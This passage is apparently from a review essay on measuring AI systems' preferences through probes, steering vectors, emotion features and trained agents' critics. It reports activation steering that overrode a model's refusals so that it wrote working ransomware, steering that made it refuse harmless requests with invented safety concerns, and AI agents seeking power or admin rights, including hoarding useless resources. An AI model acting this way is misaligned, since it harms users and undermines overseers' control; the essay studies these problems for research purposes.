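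The same vector also steered the characters. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which is evidence against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its instructions more closely. A strong positive push applied to all the text also overrode the assistant's refusals. Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 per cent, and it wrote working ransomware. A strong negative push made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns as justification. At the positive extreme, it also sometimes turned tasks down as beneath it. This makes some sense if the direction is related to how favourably the model evaluates the content it is given, but would be odd if the direction only controlled refusal.

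Steering failed on Qwen, even though the probe predicted choices better there than in Gemma. The strongest steering at comparable settings changed the chance of picking a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and steering up to 40 times harder did not produce a clear effect. The trial covered only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each word through a few of its many sub-networks, a design on which steering with a single direction often works poorly. The preference vector might still play a part in Qwen's choices, but there is no evidence of this yet, and Gemma is the only model in which the team showed they could both predict and control choices.

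Even Gemma can choose without the direction. When the team removed it from the activations at every position in the text, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement falling as low as 75 per cent. Most likely, many directions contribute to a choice, so adding a lot of one can determine the choice even though removing it changes little. A probe that reads only one direction may miss whatever determines the choice when an option is unusual.

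### Other directions that predict as well

After fitting the first probe, Gilg and colleagues removed its direction from Gemma's recorded activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this several times. Each new probe was at right angles to the earlier ones, so it could not reuse their directions, but it still predicted choices on familiar topics almost as well as the first.

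On left-out topics, prediction collapsed once the first direction was removed. The team concludes that only the first probe generalizes and that the later ones rely on topic-specific features. A test on familiar topics could not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to use a probe on a new kind of option.

Across 20 instructions and characters, the second direction still tracked the resulting preferences nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. Carrying over to a new character therefore doesn't guarantee carrying over to a new topic, or vice versa.

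### New to the probe, familiar to the network

When the team left mathematics out, it was new to the probe but not to Gemma or Qwen, which had processed huge amounts of it in training. Their developers had also trained them to act as assistants on most of these kinds of request, and had taken particular care with harmful ones. The team had also already had the models choose among the left-out tasks, because it needed those choices to check the predictions.

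The leave-one-topic-out test shows that Gemma and Qwen represent their preferences about many familiar topics in a common way. It doesn't show how they come to value a kind of option that was missing from their own training, because they may have learned what to make of each topic separately. Similarly, suppose you learn to read a friend's face while she eats soups and salads, and can then tell from her face how much she likes various desserts. Her face evidently shows her liking for food in general, but she has eaten desserts all her life, so you still don't know how she would react to a food she had never tasted.

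A common direction is still useful, because if every topic had its own, a probe could not predict how the network values tasks from a new topic. Under the four grades, a left-out topic is at most a new combination. If mathematics is left out, for example, its problems still share features with the tasks used to fit the probe, such as needing several steps and having a definite answer.

The instructions about cheese arguably come closer to testing the network. Gemma has probably never had to play someone who loves cheese, hates mathematics and faces a mathematics problem about cheese, so it is unlikely to have stored a value for that case. It had to compute one from the parts, and the probe's score moved with its choice. This combination, too, was new, this time to the network as well as the probe, although the instruction supplied both the like and the dislike.

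None of the study's tasks were out of range or required a new feature. Such tasks would be hard to find for Gemma or Qwen, because their vast training text already includes almost any harmless request a researcher could think of.

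## Can value be read off features the network already has, such as power?

Researchers fit a preference vector to a network's choices, so its score for a new kind of option depends on the kinds they have already offered. They could instead build the score from features the network already has. A language model learns to represent usefulness, money, harm and control from its training text, even if nobody has ever made it choose between them. If researchers found these features and estimated how much each one adds to or subtracts from an option's value, they could score an option that nobody has offered, such as lasting control of a computer network. They would measure the features in the option's description and add up the contributions.

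In the notation used earlier, the proposal is that V is a weighted sum of features, V(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, where φ₁(x) is the strength of the first feature in option x and w₁ is its weight. Wang and colleagues' Elo points for helpfulness and for unwelcome honesty are weights of this kind on labelled features.

### Forecasting demand for trains that didn't run yet

The idea comes from economics. In the older theory of demand, people had preferences between goods, and those preferences didn't cover a newly invented good. Kelvin Lancaster proposed in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) that people want goods for their characteristics. A car is then a bundle of characteristics such as speed, comfort and running costs, and next year's car is a new bundle of the same characteristics. Anyone who knows what these characteristics are worth to a buyer can work out what the new car is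 worth to them.

*The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), by the economist Daniel McFadden, describes a test of this approach in the San Francisco Bay Area, which was building an electric railway, BART, in the early 1970s. Planners at the time mostly used "gravity models", which predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models can predict little about the use of a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet. McFadden's team instead surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973 and modelled how their choices depended on things like cost, waiting time and the walk to the stop. In 1975, when the trains were running, the team interviewed the same people again.

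The model builds partly on Thurstone's work and turns values into probabilities in a similar way. The chance that a traveller picks option i is e^V(i) divided by the sum of e^V(j) over all available options j. To forecast BART's share, the team needed only the trains' expected fares, times and stations, and weights estimated from car and bus trips.

| Journey to work | Forecast share | Actual share | Error of the forecast (percentage points) |
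|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Car, driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast had given BART about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's was almost exactly right, but he says it was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once the trains were running. The table shows that the bus forecast was too high by more than a fifth. One accurate forecast for a new option is therefore weak evidence that the weights behind it are correct, because errors can cancel.

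BART was also a fairly easy case. By the four grades of novelty it was a new combination, because commuters already knew about fares, waits and walks. McFadden could also check his forecast once the trains opened. A developer can't safely do the same with control of a network. McFadden warns that people's perceptions of unfamiliar alternatives are unstable, especially when some attributes are hidden from direct attention. This applies to neural networks too. A researcher could have the weight on every attribute right and still get the wrong total, because the network represents the new option as having less power or more harm than the researcher expected.

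### Three rules that fit the same choices

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether the features' contributions to value simply add. Suppose an assistant cares about an option's usefulness u, the resources r the assistant would gain and the harm h the option would do, and its choices fit V = u + 0.5r − 2h. Researchers have tested it on many tasks, but each task gave it either zero or one unit of resources, and no task combined resources with harm.

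They now want to know whether the assistant would take permanent administrator rights over a company's network (u = 2, r = 10, h = 1) or summarise a report (u = 3, r = 0, h = 0). By the straight-line rule, summarising the report is worth 3 and the administrator rights are worth 2 + 5 − 2 = 5, so the assistant should prefer the rights.

But resources may have diminishing value. A rule could capture this by replacing 0.5r with 0.5 log₂(1 + r), which adds half a point each time 1 + r doubles. This gives 0 for r = 0 and 0.5 for r = 1, as before, so the new rule fits every tested choice as well as the old one. For r = 10, however, it gives 1.73 instead of 5. Or the assistant may count resources only when an option does no harm. That rule also fits the tested choices perfectly, but it gives the ten units no value.

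| How resources count | Their contribution | Total for the rights | Chance of choosing them over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | 5 | 88% |
| Diminishing | 1.73 | 1.73 | 22% |
| Only without harm | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The last column uses McFadden's formula. The rules are all ordinary. Mazeika and colleagues often found a logarithmic curve when they varied the quantity of a good, and most people would say that stolen money shouldn't count in favour of a theft.

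More tests of the same kind would never separate the three rules. Tests with somewhat larger resources would help, and many of those are safe. An option with three units of resources is worth 1.5 points under the straight line and 1 under the diminishing rule, and a researcher can find a task that brings small resources but also does a small harm. But a curve can follow the straight line up to r = 3 and bend afterwards, so the forecast for r = 10 always rests partly on an assumption about the curve's shape.

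### Where the weights come from

Economists' methods can recover weights from language models' choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies them to travel. The estimated weights were all positive for desirable attributes and negative for price. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight of one dollar of price gives the model's willingness to pay for it. Willingness to pay was about twice the human level in Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times in GPT-4o and four times in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Human weights are therefore not a safe substitute for a network's own, even when the network agrees with people about what is good and bad. The experimenters also chose the attributes and wrote them into the question, so the study doesn't show which features the models themselves use.

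A network can be built to work as proposed. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once. Their model's score for an answer is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. A feature for harmful advice got a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming got a positive weight. On a standard test of reward models, it scored 73.6, against 72.5 for the best of the other models they compared. When they multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety, scores for safe answers to risky questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

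A plain sum of features can predict human preferences about as well as any other method. This supports the proposal, but less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the weights describe what people prefer, and the network makes no choices of its own. Second, Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed while they retrained the layers that feed it, so training could have reshaped the features until a sum of them predicted preferences well. Someone reading value off an ordinary network has to use the features it already has.

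In ordinary networks, a feature's statistical weight can be a very misleading guide to its effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares features' regression weights with the effects of steering along them. In four models, the features with the largest weights typically had effects 130 to 400 times smaller than those weights implied. The sign was wrong in 50, 43, 21 and 40 per cent of cases, so in the worst model the weights predicted whether a feature pushed the answer up or down no better than chance. Attribution, a measure of how much a feature contributes to a particular output, predicted the steering effects much better.

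Those tasks weren't choices between options, so the figures may not carry over, but the cause probably does. A regression gives weight to any feature that correlates with the outcome, and features tend to correlate with each other. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models' choices among names and numbers, where weight can shift from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better.

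### Emotion vectors that nobody fitted to choices

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of weights almost entirely in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, because they start from features that already contain a judgement. They looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector per emotion, built without any data on choices.

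The researchers then wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful and engaging ones to misaligned and unsafe ones. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they prompted the model to pick the activity it would prefer, then converted the choices to Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the words describing the activity activated each emotion vector.

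Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Each vector therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the model's preferences, although it was derived from fiction about other characters. This is the closest anyone has come to the proposal, because building the vectors required no data on the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues' probe was trained on thousands of choices before being tested on a new topic.

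Some of the strength of the correlations could be luck, because the team had 171 vectors and highlighted strong examples. If the 64 activities were independent of each other, the best of 171 unrelated random vectors would reach about 0.34 by chance, far below the observed 0.71. But the activities come in eight groups, some obviously pleasant and some obviously vile. If only the groups mattered, the effective sample size would be eight, and the best of 171 random vectors could easily pass 0.8. The actual effective sample size is somewhere between eight and 64. The correlations also have the signs anybody would have predicted, with bliss going with liked activities and hostility with disliked ones, which luck wouldn't ensure. The more troubling possibility is that the vectors merely tell decent activities from nasty ones. A stricter test would check whether "blissful" also ranks the activities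 within a single category.

Steering experiments give independent support. The team added an emotion vector at the words of half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against an equally rated rival, an activity's chance of being chosen would rise from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent with "blissful" and fall to about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions tested, the more a vector correlated with preference, the more it shifted preference when added (r = 0.85). The team had picked the 35 to include strong correlations in both directions, which tends to inflate r, but the pattern would be hard to explain if the vectors were unrelated to the choice.

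The push was half the usual size of the activations and was applied at several layers, whereas Gilg and colleagues needed at most 6 per cent. A push that strong may make the model read the activity as a different one, not just like the same one more. Sofroniew and colleagues also note that the preferences are stated ones.

Even taken at face value, the result covers only part of the proposal. "Blissful" is an evaluative feature, not a descriptive one, so by the time it is active, the network has already combined the factors that go into its evaluation. A researcher can read off the evaluation without listing those factors or assigning them weights, which is a great advantage, but learns nothing about how power affects it. The team also did not combine several features into a total and test the total. Evidence about the factors themselves has to come from work on power.

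### Power in the option and a taste for power

Mazeika and colleagues provide the closest behavioural evidence. They labelled each outcome for how much personal power it would give an AI, separating coercive power, which relies on physical force, from non-coercive power. They then correlated these labels with each model's utility scores. Non-coercive power correlated moderately with utility in most models, large and small. The correlation for coercive power became strongly negative as models grew more capable, though some capable models were exceptions.

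In the worked example, a single weight for "power" would average a liking and an aversion and get both wrong. The model of value therefore needs either an additive rule with at least two power features or a rule in which force changes the value of power. The correlations aren't weights, however. Becoming Google's Chief Technology Officer brings an AI power along with prestige and interesting work, so a model that cared only about interesting work would still show a positive correlation between power and value. The power scores also came from labels that the researchers attached to the outcomes, so they don't show whether the models represent power in the same way, or at all.

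Several teams have found directions inside models that they call "power". Most of them start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, in which power is one of ten values, alongside others such as security, tradition and benevolence. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of texts that differ in whether the people in them act on a given value, with the situation kept as similar as possible. They got the direction from a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Matching the situations mattered because, in a first version, the texts about "security" kept mentioning digital and financial matters, and the direction tracked those topics. A feature for power could just as easily turn out to track politics or system administration.

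When the team pushed Llama and other models along these directions, the models gave more advice that favoured the chosen value. The method worked less well for power than for other values, which may be because the power direction also promotes unrelated words. In one Llama model, it promotes "politician", but also "however", "lifetime" and a term from web programming, while the direction for achievement promotes "perseverance" and "persistence".

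The strongest evidence linking these features to choices comes from Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They collected a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to real user questions, sorted them by whether they expressed a given value, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a vector for that value. They then steered the model with these vectors in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power increased both, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. They had not used the games to find the vectors, so this is a fair test on new material. It shows that a power direction can change what a model does when power is available.

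However, these vectors represent a taste for power, meaning how someone who wants power talks or acts. The proposal needs a feature for how much power an option contains, regardless of who is choosing or whether they want it. A monk and a tyrant can agree exactly on how much power a throne confers, which is φ in the weighted sum, while differing on w, the weight they give it. Steering along a taste for power changes w, or simply makes the model play a more domineering character, and it doesn't measure what w was beforehand. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses explicit role-play to build its vector for "power-seeking inclination", contrasting the answers a model gives when told to be someone who maximises power with those it gives when told to be someone who values humility.

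A preference for power is also hard to change on its own. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 20 such values from about 26,000 examples and compared the angles between them with the circle. The best method's match was moderate in a pre-trained Qwen model, with a rank correlation of 0.51, and weaker in the version trained as an assistant, at 0.33. With the methods that matched the circle better, steering towards one value also strengthened its neighbours and weakened its opposites. Strengthening "power" to see what it contributes therefore changes other values too. Some other methods steered about as well even though their directions bore almost no relation to the circle, so successful steering doesn't prove that a direction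 represents the value it is labelled with.

No published study appears to close this gap. To do so, a study would need to find a feature for the power an option confers without using choices, much as Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion features using stories. It would then need to measure that feature in options and show that it predicts which of them the network takes, and that changing the feature changes the choice. Until a study does this, any value for "lasting control of a computer network" that a researcher calculates from a power feature rests on conjecture about whether the feature represents power and how much weight the neural network gives it.

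### Power as a means

A deeper reason to doubt that power has a weight of its own is that people mostly want power for what they can do with it. Philosophers call this instrumental value, as opposed to final value, which a thing has for its own sake.

Valuing power as a means and valuing it for itself lead to different predictions. Say an assistant values only finishing its job, at 10 points. If it expects to succeed 40 per cent of the time without administrator rights and 90 per cent of the time with them, the rights are worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If the rights would raise its chance of success only from 95 to 96 per cent, they are worth 0.1 points. Once the job is finished, they are worth nothing. An assistant that valued the rights for themselves, for example at 2 points, would value them equally in all three situations.

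Suppose that researchers fit a weight for power to a set of ordinary tasks in which extra rights hardly ever help. For the first assistant, they will find a weight near zero and conclude that it doesn't value power. They will be right about every task in the set, but off by a factor of about 50 when the assistant meets a job that it can only do well with control of the network. The power feature could be equally strong in both cases, but power helps with the goal much more in the second, and a sum with no term for that can't represent the difference.

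There is some evidence that models value situations as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20 per cent chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starts as means should give them 0.7 and 0.2. The team fitted the values of the endings that worked best, then checked how closely the model's scores for all four situations followed this rule. Larger models followed it more closely. The fit stayed poor when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't produce the effect. The results suggest that large models score a situation partly by where it leads, but they come from stated preferences over toy scenarios and don't show that the models value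 power in particular as a means.

Low rates of power-seeking in ordinary tests don't establish how a model values power. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of frontier models, reports an overall power-seeking rate of 1.82 per cent, with resource acquisition at 0.87 per cent. Human checkers agreed with the automatic judge on 40 of the 51 flagged cases they reviewed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro readily sought power when the task explicitly called for it. The low overall rate is as consistent with a model that would take power whenever its task depended on it, if few of the tested tasks did, as with a model that has no inclination to seek power.

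Valuing power for its own sake is easier to detect than valuing it as a means. A model that likes power for its own sake should take it even when it is useless, and researchers can safely offer useless power, such as the title of administrator over an empty machine. A model that wants power only as a means will turn that offer down, but its refusal doesn't show whether it would accept control of a machine that matters to its goal. Predicting that choice from features would require measuring what the model is trying to achieve and how much it expects control to help. An evaluative feature such as "blissful" might already reflect both, if the network works out an option's consequences while it reads the description.

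## What do trained agents do with objects they never saw in training?

Testing a language model on something new is hard because nobody can list everything its training text described. This problem doesn't arise with small agents that learn from scratch in a simulated maze, because the experimenter creates every object they meet and so knows which ones are new to them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training shapes what an agent later pursues. Each agent moved around an 8 by 8 grid, with a new layout of walls every time, and saw the grid as a small colour picture. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal, an object of a fixed colour and shape such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross,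 diamond, plus and ring).

The team trained one agent on each goal. They then copied these agents and trained each copy further on one of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor (an object that gave no reward) in at least one stage.

In each test, the team put two objects in a maze and ran the agent 100 times, counting how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The test objects came in four colours (the three goal colours and green) and six shapes (the four goal shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond), which makes 24 objects and 276 pairs. In 210 of those pairs, at least one object had a colour or shape that had never earned any agent a reward.

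Almost every object was new to each agent. To an agent trained only on red crosses, a blue ring was as unfamiliar as a green circle.

### One score for each object

Training gave the agents no reason to have stable preferences between objects, because no maze contained more than one object worth reaching. They could have wandered about or gone to whichever object was nearer. Brown and Young tested for stable preferences by fitting one Elo score per object to three quarters of an agent's object pairs, then using the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.7 per cent of pairs, excluding those where the agent reached the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

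The order must extend to many of the unfamiliar objects. If the scores had been perfect on the 66 pairs of familiar colours and shapes but at chance on the other 210, they would have been right only about 62 per cent of the time, assuming near-ties were equally common in both groups.

However, the team held out pairs of objects from the fit, not individual objects. Each object appears in 23 pairs, and about 17 of those went into the fit, so an agent's score for the green circle comes from its choices between green circles and other objects. Mazeika and colleagues' test of probes on language models had the same limitation. The result shows that the agents' choices among new objects were consistent with each other, but not that anyone could have predicted them before the agents made any.

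Agents can also rank these objects consistently without pursuing most of them. Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither object at zero, and the objects scored below zero on average. Agents whose training had covered more colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

### Shape, colour and early goals

To see what an agent valued, the team averaged its scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross fit this pattern, strongly preferring crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

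Goals learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage.

Early goals could also stop new ones from forming. An agent that learned to pursue a red object before training on a red cross came to value red more, but crosses much less, than an agent trained on the red cross alone. So when two goals shared a feature, agents rewarded for the same two objects in a different order could end up with different preferences.

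### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with a ten-variable model and simulates how training would change those variables.

The method describes an object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A green circle has a 1 for green, a 1 for circle and a 0 everywhere else. The ten variables w are the "latent variables" of the name, and the object's value is

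V = φ · Sw.

S is a matrix that determines how fast the simulated agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. An object's value here is the sum of a contribution from its colour and one from its shape. McFadden's formula gives the probability that the agent reaches each object first, with reaching neither as a third option with value 0.

To simulate a stage of training without a distractor, the program changes w in small steps, always in the direction that most increases

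J = p + τh(p).

Here p is the chance of reaching the goal, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half. The constant τ sets the strength of the entropy term, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The steps stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

Early goals persist in the model because a second stage starts from the w that the first one produced. If the second goal is the same colour as the first, its value usually starts closer to 1/τ than it would in an untrained agent, so the simulated agent learns less about the new shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning blocking.

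All the simulated agents share the same S, τ and starting value for w, a total of 57 numbers. A second program adjusts these numbers until the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible. The fitted numbers make it possible to work out what the model predicts for an agent trained on a red diamond.

| Object | Value before training | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Red diamond (the goal) | −1.76 | 1.43 |
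| Red circle | −2.11 | 0.26 |
| Green diamond | −1.43 | −0.20 |
| Green circle | −1.78 | −1.37 |

The model predicts that this agent, given a choice between a red circle and a green diamond, would reach the circle first in 42 per cent of attempts, the diamond first in 26 per cent, and neither in 32 per cent.

Brown and Young measured the model's error with KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. They fitted the 57 numbers to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the choices of agents with the remaining histories. The error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for giving all three outcomes equal chances. No additive model can get below 0.125 on the full data, even if it fits every agent separately. The method also worked for agents with two stages of training when they had fitted the numbers only to agents with one stage. The error was then 0.185, compared with 0.378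 for equal chances.

The model identified the right object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, but this was measured on the data used to fit it. Accuracy fell to 79.0 per cent when the team excluded attempts that reached neither object. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well as the full model, so order matters less overall than the individual cases suggest.

### The colour and shapes that never earned a reward

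Brown and Young give no separate accuracy for green, circles and hollow diamonds. All their tests of the model held out training histories, never objects. The fitted S contains numbers for circles because other agents had faced circles in the tests. S would have no numbers for a shape that no agent had faced, so the method could not make a prediction.

It is also unclear whether green appeared in training. The paper's main text lists green among the distractors' colours, but a caption says it appeared only in tests. Circles and hollow diamonds are clearer examples of objects not seen in training.

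The fitted numbers in S give some evidence of how the agents treated those two shapes, because one can use them to calculate how far training on one feature raises the value of another. This figure is 1.28 between diamonds and circles, but almost exactly zero between diamonds and hollow diamonds. Training on rings, which are hollow, raises the value of hollow diamonds (0.73) more than that of circles (0.25). The agents apparently grouped shapes by whether they were solid or hollow and paid little attention to the outline. A researcher who expected an agent trained on diamonds to value hollow diamonds would probably have been wrong, because the agent had learned a different feature from the researcher's idea of "diamond".

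Brown and Young fitted the ten latent variables to the agents' behaviour and did not look for anything corresponding to them in the activations, so "latent" does not mean that the variables were found inside the network. The success of the fit shows that a simple rule describes how training affects these agents' choices, but leaves open whether the networks compute value in a similar way.

### The same training, different preferences

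Brown and Young trained each agent only once, from a single random starting point. Other maze experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour seems to have outweighed shape, the opposite of Brown and Young's main pattern.

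In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of them also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem.

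This happens because computers store each pixel's colour as red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can recognise a yellow line from either its red or its green values, and both work equally well in training. An agent that relies on green values will treat a green line as its goal, while one that relies on red values will head for the yellow gem. In a version with black backgrounds, agents offered a red line and a green line were split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

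Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Even a complete record of an agent's training isn't always enough to predict its preference for a new object. Latent policy gradients would make the same prediction for all 100 agents trained on the yellow line, and any single prediction about the green line would be wrong for many of them. Those agents must differ in their weights. This is a good reason to look inside an agent, because its network may contain information about its preferences that its training history doesn't.

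### When a capable agent pursues the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

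Another of the team's games is closer to the question of whether a system seeks power for its own sake. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had been useful in training only for opening chests, but the agent pursued them as if they were worth having in themselves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured this tendency by counting the keys its agents carried in test levels where they could reach at most three chests, so any keys beyond three were useless.

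### Reading the critic

Researchers can sometimes read a value signal from a game-playing agent without fitting a probe. The agents discussed here all learned by a method that gives the network two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present situation. This estimate is the agent's value function, and training uses it to improve the actor. Researchers can edit the picture the agent sees and watch how the estimate changes, without letting the agent act.

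In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues traced a CoinRun critic's estimates to objects on the screen. The estimated chance of finishing the level once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. To check their analysis, they edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. They found understandable features only in agents trained on many different levels.

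The background shape is a small example of an unfamiliar object whose value can be read from inside the network. The network assigned it a value by treating it as something familiar.

Langosco and colleagues found that a critic's estimate can be a poor guide to what the agent does. Their CoinRun critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable, which the agent had never experienced. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stayed there or come back, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Moving right leads to the wall on ordinary levels, so no test on those levels would have exposed the difference.

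*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy* links internal representations more directly to action. Researchers could send a maze agent to other squares by changing how it represented the location of its goal, although sending it far from its usual path to the top-right corner was harder. This shows that the agent used a representation of where its goal was, but it doesn't show how much the agent would value a different object.

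### Editing a game to see what the critic values

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran the most systematic test of a critic so far, in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The player earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. The researchers took situations from 10,000 games, changed one or two details, and checked whether the critic's estimates changed as the game's rules implied they should.

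A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The team took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond and made three altered versions of each, one without the diamond, one without the pickaxe and one without either. The critic valued the original most highly in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, it did so in 87.7 per cent of cases. The critic also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of cases.

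Replacing the agent's possessions from early in a game with those from later in the same game usually lowered the critic's estimate. The critic seems to treat a full inventory as a sign that the agent has already earned most of the available rewards, so an extra tool tends to lower the estimate unless it makes something valuable possible, as the pickaxe does when there is a diamond to collect. This makes it unlikely that the critic passed the diamond test by simply adding one bonus for diamonds and another for pickaxes.

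The same shortcut causes mistakes. The critic typically gives a lower value to a scene with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone.

These experiments come close to reading an option's value from inside the agent, because the critic assigns a value to an edited situation before the agent acts in it. But all the edits rearranged things the agent had encountered in training, such as diamonds, pickaxes and plants, so the edited scenes were at most new combinations by the four grades of novelty. Naderi and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the game's rules, not with the agent's choices in the edited scenes, so they could have missed a gap between actor and critic like the one in CoinRun.

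### Robots that never learned from rewards

Some agents have no critic because they learned by imitation. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for value-like signals in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. These models were trained only to copy demonstrated actions.

The main data came from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at tasks such as pushing a plate. The researchers fitted linear probes to the models' activations to predict a value for each moment of an attempt. In successful attempts, this value was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left, so a moment 50 steps before success counted as 0.61. Every moment of a failed attempt counted as 0. The researchers tested the probes on a split by demonstration, which held out some attempts at every task, and on a split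 by task, which held out whole tasks.

| Collection of robot tasks | Model | New attempts at known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| CALVIN-D | OpenVLA | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| RobotWin | Pi0.5 | 0.87 | −0.85 |

The figures are R², the share of the variation a probe accounts for. A negative figure means the probe's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. RobotWin had the best result on known tasks and by far the worst on new tasks. The rank correlation on new tasks was only 0.11, so the probe's errors were not just a matter of scale. A test on new attempts at known tasks would not have revealed this failure.

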